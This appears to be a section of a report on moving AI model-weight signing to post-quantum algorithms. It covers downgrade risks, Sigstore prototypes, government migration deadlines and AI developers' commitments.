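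The hospital's older models need an exception that a backdated signature can't exploit. It should cover only files whose ECDSA signatures have a post-quantum timestamp from before the cut-off, or whose hashes the hospital has already recorded.

### Does agility create new weaknesses?

Some engineers object that flexible systems are easier to attack. In a downgrade attack, the attacker gets a verifier to use a weaker algorithm than it could have used. Programs that offer more algorithms also contain more code, and more of that code is largely untested.

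The best-known examples involve web tokens, where some servers took the choice of signature algorithm from the data they were supposed to check. According to Trail of Bits, some programs accepted tokens that named "none" as their algorithm, so anyone could write a token that passed. In another flaw, people could forge a token using only a public key by naming a different algorithm from the one the server expected.

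In Sigstore, the verifier's own settings determine which algorithms to accept. Each approved combination specifies both a signature algorithm and a hash function, so a user can't pair a strong signature algorithm with MD5. Trail of Bits tested the restriction with a private copy of Sigstore's log that accepted only ECDSA on P-521 and RSA-4096. The log accepted a P-521 signature and rejected one made with the usual P-256.

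That test shows that a log can reject an algorithm when somebody submits an entry, but not that every verifier will reject it. The problem in the table also remains, because settings that accept either ECDSA or ML-DSA allow a downgrade even though the attacker can't change them.

Barker and colleagues accept much of the objection. They warn that complex negotiation invites downgrade attacks, and they recommend protecting the negotiation, offering few options and removing algorithms once they are disallowed. Model signing has the advantage that the signer and verifier don't negotiate. The hospital can write down in advance which signatures it requires from each publisher.

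Texas Instruments' calculators show the risk of building a system around one fixed algorithm. For hardware that can't be changed, Barker and colleagues advise choosing the most conservative algorithm available. Other systems are safer with two or three approved algorithms and a reliable way to disable any one of them than with a single fixed algorithm or many options.

### What the signing tools support

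Sigstore has prepared for post-quantum signatures but had not announced a finished migration by late 2026. Sigstore (2025) planned to let users experiment with ML-DSA early, while the public service waited for a well-tested implementation in the standard cryptography package of Go, the language most of Sigstore is written in. The project has since added ML-DSA-65 and ML-DSA-87 to its list of approved algorithms. Under Hayden-IO's proposal, though, the public log still wouldn't accept entries with post-quantum signatures, because they take up too much space.

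OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 Sigstore* (2026) reports that the community had proposed a timetable but still had to work out the design. Sigstore (2026) lists only ECDSA, Ed25519 and RSA for signing in its description of the code library that Sigstore's services share.

Many other projects depend on these decisions. Sigstore (2026) lists Homebrew, PyPI for Python and Maven Central for Java among the package registries that have adopted its signed statements, along with NVIDIA's model catalogue. Those statements can't be post-quantum until Sigstore adopts post-quantum signatures or the registries add them another way.

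| Tool | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sigstore's public service | ML-DSA on the approved list; design for the services still in progress |
| OpenSSF model-signing tool, version 1.1.1 | Documentation describes only elliptic-curve keys |
| The Update Framework | Specification defines RSA, Ed25519 and ECDSA, and lets users add others |
| Hardware security modules | Depends on the product; Amazon's key service, which runs on such modules, has offered ML-DSA since June 2025 |
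| Operating systems | Windows Server and Linux distributions include the new algorithms |
| Package registries that use Sigstore | Their Sigstore signatures depend on Sigstore's migration |

An operating system that can compute ML-DSA signatures may still not accept them on applications, so the entry for operating systems is less encouraging than it looks. Developers who ship programs for Windows, Macs or phones can use only the signature algorithms that Microsoft, Apple or Google accepts. Buyers of hardware security modules should also ask whether the maker can add algorithms later.

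Although TUF is flexible, Sigstore still had to decide in 2025 how to sign its root files after the transition and whether one file could hold both old and new keys. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* describes a file of trusted keys that Sigstore can change without users having to update their software. This makes it easy to replace a key, but the software must still support the new key's algorithm.

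A laboratory doesn't have to wait for any of these projects. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, has included ML-DSA and SLH-DSA since April 2025. The laboratory could use OpenSSL to sign `model.sig` and publish the result as an extra file. Customers would need a small script to check the extra signature, which would protect only those who required it.

### Three prototypes for Sigstore

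The most detailed public test comes from Kevin Conner, an engineer at Red Hat. Conner (2026), in *Quantum Proofing Sigstore*, built three working prototypes:

- In the log prototype, Rekor signs its timestamps and roots with both ECDSA and ML-DSA-87. Certificates don't change.
- In the double-signature prototype, Fulcio adds an ML-DSA signature to every certificate. Old verifiers ignore it, and new ones require both signatures.
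- In the batch prototype, Fulcio collects up to 295 certificates in a Merkle tree and signs only the root, once with each type of algorithm.

| | Sigstore today | Log prototype | Double-signature prototype | Batch prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 0.75 KB | 0.75 KB | 7.9 KB | 0.55 KB |
| Log storage per signature | 1.7 KB | 6.4 KB | 19.3 KB | 0.49 KB |
| Signature file for the user | 6.5 KB | 16.9 KB | 43.6 KB | 15.1 KB |
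| Do old verifiers still work? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The differences matter more to Sigstore, which has to store a log entry for every signature, than to people who download models. Batching uses the least storage, but everyone has to update their software, and signers have to wait until a batch fills or a timer runs out. Conner measured sizes but not speeds, and lists benchmarks at scale as an open question. No one appears to have published a timed test of a complete migration of model signatures.

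Protecting only the log does not stop an attacker from forging a certificate, but it makes the forgery easier to detect. Conner calls this "PQC monitoring" rather than post-quantum signing, and intends it to be combined with one of the two ways of protecting certificates.

Even in those combinations, the file's signature uses ECDSA. The short life of each key's certificate limits the risk. It expires within minutes, and an attacker who derives the key later can't forge an earlier log timestamp if the verifier requires ML-DSA on the timestamp. If an attacker could derive the key before its certificate expired, the file would also need a post-quantum signature.

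Old verifiers ignore the ML-DSA signature in the double-signature prototype, so a forger can still fool them by leaving it out. Sigstore's 2025 plan listed this problem, which it called signature stripping, among its open questions. New verifiers avoid it only if they reject certificates without an ML-DSA signature, so Sigstore will eventually have to stop supporting those certificates.

Conner's experience also supports the case for agility. Where Sigstore's code already chose the verification method from the type of key, adding a second signature to the log meant changing about ten lines. Elsewhere he had to work around Go's certificate software, which rejected ML-DSA keys, and around databases and message formats designed for small signatures.

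Blauzvern's *Simplicity through Transparency* proposes redesigning Sigstore around its transparency log instead of adding larger signatures to every part. Users would need little more than a signed log root to verify a file, and a new log entry format would avoid most of the extra storage. This design would suit large model archives, but it would make the log's keys, its witnesses and the copies of its roots even more important.

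## Migration deadlines and what AI developers have committed to

Sigstore's developers are still working out how to move to post-quantum signatures, but several governments have set migration dates for the systems they control. US civilian agencies have separate deadlines for encryption and signatures, while most of the other timetables give one set of dates for both.

| Whose systems | Encryption | Signatures | Everything else |
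|---|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases from 1 January 2027, all use by 31 December 2031 | The same dates, with firmware and software signing first | Overall goal of 2035 |
| The most important US civilian federal systems | 31 December 2030 | 31 December 2031 | 2035 |
| US federal contractors, under a planned rule | 31 December 2030 | 31 December 2030 | Not specified |
| Large UK organisations | 1 January 2031 for the most urgent work | The same | 2035 |
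| EU member states | End of 2030 for high-risk uses | The same | 2035, as far as feasible |

### US national security systems

CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms for national security systems, has the strictest timetable. These are mostly military and intelligence systems, and Stern includes weapons, GPS and classified networks. Under NSA guidance from December 2024, new purchases must comply from 1 January 2027 unless the agency makes an exception. Operators have until 31 December 2030 to phase out equipment that can't support the new algorithms, and must use the algorithms by 31 December 2031.

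The NSA wanted software and firmware signatures to switch to quantum-resistant algorithms first. Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024) quotes its instructions to begin immediately, prefer the new algorithms by 2025 and use them exclusively by 2030. The December 2024 edition doesn't repeat those dates but still calls software and firmware signing more urgent than other uses of signatures. Even a device built for easy upgrades may need a quantum-resistant root of trust years before its other parts change.

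These rules may also improve products that hospitals and companies buy. According to Stern, the NSA planned to rewrite all of its security requirements for commercial product types by the end of 2026. At a minimum, each set will require quantum-resistant updates. A manufacturer that builds such an update system for the military may ship it to all its customers, though the NSA can't force it to.

The OMS format for signed models would not meet CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms, even if its signing tool supported ML-DSA. The list requires SHA-384 or SHA-512 for general hashing, but the OMS tool offers SHA-256, BLAKE2 and BLAKE3 for model files. The NSA excludes SHA-256 because it wants a larger security margin, which doesn't imply that SHA-256 is weak. A laboratory with military customers would need SHA-384 or SHA-512 as well as ML-DSA-87, the only general-purpose signature algorithm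 on the list. The NSA also allows LMS and XMSS for software and firmware, but it is unclear from its guidance whether model weights count as software.

### The executive order and the budget office

On 22 June 2026, President Trump signed *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), an order that sets dates for civilian agencies. It is number 14412 in the White House's official text and the online Federal Register (2026), but another White House page gives it as 14409, which may explain why other accounts disagree on the number.

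The order covers systems that agencies have designated as high-value and systems where a security failure would do the most serious harm, two groups that overlap. Both must use post-quantum methods to agree on encryption keys by 31 December 2030, and post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. The 2030 date applies only to encryption keys on these systems, so Otto (2026) overstates the change in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* by writing that the order moved the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030.

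The order's background section suggests why signatures get an extra year. It warns that adversaries may be collecting data now to decrypt later, but it doesn't mention forgery. An NSA web page published in October lists "Trust Now, Forge Later" alongside that threat.

Companies that sell to the government could face an earlier deadline. The White House gave the council that writes federal purchasing rules until 19 December 2026 to propose a rule requiring "covered contractors" to follow NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. The order makes no exception for signatures, so a contractor might have to change its signatures a year before the agency it supplies. Whether the rule would apply to an AI laboratory with federal customers depends on how the council defines a covered contractor.

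Two days after the order, the White House budget office told agencies how to carry it out. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) gave them 120 days, until 22 October, to submit a plan. It added systems with highly sensitive data to the priority list and set 2035 as the target for everything else. Agencies must also identify systems that can't support post-quantum algorithms and replace or retire those first.

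His memorandum covers two uses of signatures that matter for AI. Agencies must move hardware attestation to post-quantum algorithms so that attackers can't impersonate devices, and their software must issue and check post-quantum tokens. An AI agent that works for a federal agency would therefore need new credentials. The memorandum doesn't mention AI models or their weights.

It also understates the size of the new signatures. Vought gives about 1 to 2 kilobytes for ML-DSA, but even the smallest version's signatures are larger than that. An agency that planned its token headers around his figure could run out of space.

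Agencies must align their plans with NIST's IR 8547, the 2024 draft by Moody and colleagues. Stern lists 2035 as NIST's proposed date for disallowing quantum-vulnerable public-key algorithms. The draft would discourage weaker keys, such as 2,048-bit RSA, after 2030, but an ECDSA key on P-256, Sigstore's default curve, could stay in use until the end of 2035. That is four years longer than the order allows on the most important systems, so if a laboratory followed only the draft, its signatures could be out of date for some federal customers.

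An agency could meet a deadline to "use" post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031 and still accept ECDSA, which would leave it open to forgeries. The NSA is more explicit that operators should prefer the new algorithms at first and then, as products mature, accept nothing else. Stern warns that almost nothing less than revoking the old credentials, or letting them expire, will make a network quantum-resistant.

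### The December advisory

On 2 December 2026, 30 days before its purchasing rule takes effect, the NSA published an advisory calling for faster migration. The accompanying press release mentions the undisclosed weaknesses as well as quantum computers. It asks operators to:

- list the algorithms, signatures and firmware checks they depend on
- put quantum-resistant firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust first
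- write CNSA 2.0 into purchase contracts
- plan for equipment already in use, replacing hardware if necessary
- leave enough memory and processing power for future algorithms
- report systems that remain vulnerable.

The NSA prioritizes firmware and roots of trust because they may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. So a buyer who accepts a machine with the wrong algorithm in January may later have to replace it.

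The advisory is for owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems. A hospital, a model hub or an AI laboratory without such customers may follow it but doesn't have to. The press release sets no new deadline, so it mainly adds urgency to dates the NSA had already announced.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's NCSC responded the same day under a headline that advised "urgent action", but its chief executive, Richard Horne, directed the call for speed at organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complicated technical dependencies. Otto quotes him as advising most others to improve their general security and take "a measured approach" to migration.

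The NCSC's migration deadlines, listed in KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*, are 2028 for a plan, 2031 for the most urgent work and 2035 for everything else. The NCSC did not bring any of these dates forward. Woollacott's (2026) *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reports that the agency told organisations to keep to them after Anthropic published its lattice research. The NCSC expects smaller businesses to receive the new algorithms through ordinary updates from their suppliers. That would suit a clinic that gets its AI software from a large vendor, but it won't help with a model the clinic downloaded itself and checks with its own script.

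The NCSC followed up on 3 December with *Cryptographic agility*, a post that treats the ability to change algorithms as part of the migration. KBY Technologies reports that the agency expects at least two steps, first adding the new algorithms and then withdrawing the old ones. An organisation whose software has a fixed algorithm may therefore have to pay for two rounds of changes.

In 2025, EU member states agreed on a common roadmap for moving to post-quantum cryptography. They are to begin by the end of 2026, finish migrating high-risk uses by the end of 2030, and migrate as much of the rest as possible by 2035. The roadmap also calls for quantum-safe software and firmware updates by default from the end of 2030. It coordinates national plans and does not itself legally bind companies.

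According to the mobile industry association GSMA, the Czech cybersecurity agency wants firmware and software signing to change "as soon as possible" but allows until 2030 or the early 2030s for encryption. The US civilian timetable puts encryption first. The Czech order makes more sense for a device whose verifier can't change.

### What AI developers have promised

Anthropic and OpenAI have the earliest date among the large AI developers. In their joint statement of 5 December, they said they were bringing forward the migration of "our own systems" from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems to finish earlier. They didn't define "critical" or mention signatures, model weights or updates.

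Google has set a 2029 deadline for its own migration, which Otto describes as a change of encryption. Microsoft announced in 2025 that it aimed to finish migrating its products and services by 2033. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that on 2 December, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly urged organisations to migrate as soon as possible. Meta and NVIDIA, which both play a large part in open models, are not on that list. NVIDIA's signed catalogue is the best-documented use of OMS.

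A promise to migrate "our own systems" could reasonably include the machines that sign releases. It could also mean only internal networks, staff logins and connections to customers. Even on the generous reading, a laboratory can't complete the job alone, because others control many of the verifiers:

| What the laboratory signs or checks | Who else has to act |
|---|---|
| Published weights | Users, who must install and require a new verifier |
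| Applications for Macs, Windows and phones | Apple, Microsoft and Google, which decide what their systems accept |
| Attestation reports from rented or purchased chips | The chip makers |
| Signatures made through Sigstore | Sigstore's developers and operators |

Outsiders can considerably slow a change in how software is signed, as OpenAI's experience earlier in 2026 shows. It needed about a month to retire a Mac signing certificate, even though it was changing only the key and keeping the same type of signature. By June 2027, a laboratory could be signing everything with ML-DSA while many of its customers would still accept a forged ECDSA signature.

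Migration is simpler for weights that never leave the company. If Anthropic or OpenAI signs the weights it moves between its own servers, it controls both the signer and the verifier and could replace both within six months. Neither company has publicly confirmed that it does this. Rented servers make migration more complicated because the company may depend on the provider's hardware to prove what is running.

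Ma quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who wrote after a briefing that organisations should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. His company sells protection for web traffic, so he has a financial interest in faster migration. He also appears to know more about the weaknesses than the public does.

### Laws, standards and safety frameworks

AI laws tend to specify an outcome and leave the method to the developer. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter how they behave. It also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models adequately. A developer could sign its weights to help meet either requirement, but the relevant articles don't mention digital signatures. Access controls and recorded hashes could serve some of the same purposes.

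California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. That protection could include signing, but the duty doesn't cover weights that a laboratory has already released. A hospital depends on signatures for those released weights. The safety frameworks that AI companies publish have concentrated on theft, which calls for different defences from the distribution of altered weights.

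Voluntary guidance is more specific. NIST's 2024 advice on developing generative AI securely recommends that developers supply hashes or digital signatures with their models. In May 2025 the NSA and partner agencies recommended quantum-resistant signatures for the datasets used to train AI systems. That is close to what model signing needs, but it covers the training data and not the finished weights. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends that medical devices authenticate their software and firmware, which could include a model built into a scanner.

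The federal order leaves a similar gap. It specifies which algorithms agencies must use for digital signatures, but not what they must sign. An agency that checked ECDSA signatures on its models would have to replace those signatures on an important system by the end of 2031, while an agency that loaded unsigned models would have no signatures to replace, even though its models would be easier to tamper with.

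### Deadlines compared with lifetimes

The final dates seem to give software plenty of time but come late for hardware. The table assumes that an organisation puts each item into service in December 2026 with an old signature algorithm and never changes the algorithm. The lifetimes are illustrative and based on the figures given earlier for each kind of device.

| In service from December 2026 | Lifetime | Out of service | Years in use after the 2031 deadline | Years in use after 2035 |
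|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre accelerator | 6 years | 2032 | 1 | 0 |
| Hospital's AI model | 10 years | 2036 | 5 | 1 |
| Connected device | 15 years | 2041 | 10 | 6 |
| Industrial controller | 30 years | 2056 | 25 | 21 |

The hospital can re-sign or timestamp its model, so that row need not be a problem. The makers of the other three may have neither option. For them, the purchase date matters more than the official end of the migration, so the NSA's 2027 rule is more useful than its 2031 rule. The civilian order sets no equivalent date for purchases. Vought does tell agencies to require post-quantum support in product categories where CISA lists it as available, but a private hospital has to write that requirement into its own contracts.

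Hardware has a five-year lead time, so chips whose design starts now will arrive just as the federal deadline for signatures passes. Buyers who need compliant chips by then will have to choose from designs already under way.

Setting an earlier deadline for a laboratory, such as 2027 instead of 2030, also does not by itself make customers stop accepting its old key.

### Haste and immature software

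The case for moving quickly is stronger than it was in the autumn. The undisclosed weaknesses may affect signatures, so outsiders can't safely base their plans on a break coming in the 2030s. Migration is also slow, so anyone who waits for confirmation will probably finish too late.

Migrating quickly also carries risks. By Bernstein's rough estimate, severe bugs are much more likely in new ML-DSA software than in the long-used code for Ed25519. In arguing against hybrids, the NSA notes that more security products fail because of faulty implementation or configuration than because of broken algorithms. Vought lets civilian agencies use hybrids after weighing the trade-offs, but describes them as a resource-intensive stopgap.

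Official testing could catch some faults before products reach users, but it takes time. The White House order gives NIST 180 days to revise its validation process for cryptographic products so that approvals come faster. The change will help if products spend most of that time waiting in a queue, but it could do harm if testing becomes less thorough.

Hardware is the hardest case because late migration and implementation errors can both be permanent. A chip made in 2027 with only ECDSA in its ROM can't be updated to verify ML-DSA signatures, nor can a faulty ML-DSA verifier in ROM be repaired. This favours LMS or XMSS for firmware, since both rely on well-studied hash functions and the NSA reported validated products as early as 2024.

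A laboratory can migrate its model weight signing quickly with less risk. A hybrid signature keeps the old check in place in case the new software wrongly accepts a forgery. If the new software rejects a valid signature, the hospital loses some time but keeps running its current model. Agent tokens can wait slightly longer for well-tested libraries, but their long-lived trust anchors can't.

Stern offers a sample schedule for an orderly migration. In year 0 an organisation commits to buying only equipment with a quantum-resistant root of trust. It sets up a new trust anchor in year 1, issues new credentials in year 2, and begins retiring equipment it can't upgrade in year 3. It considers switching off the old anchor only from year 4. An organisation that started in January 2027 would reach year 4 in 2031, the year of the federal deadline for signatures.
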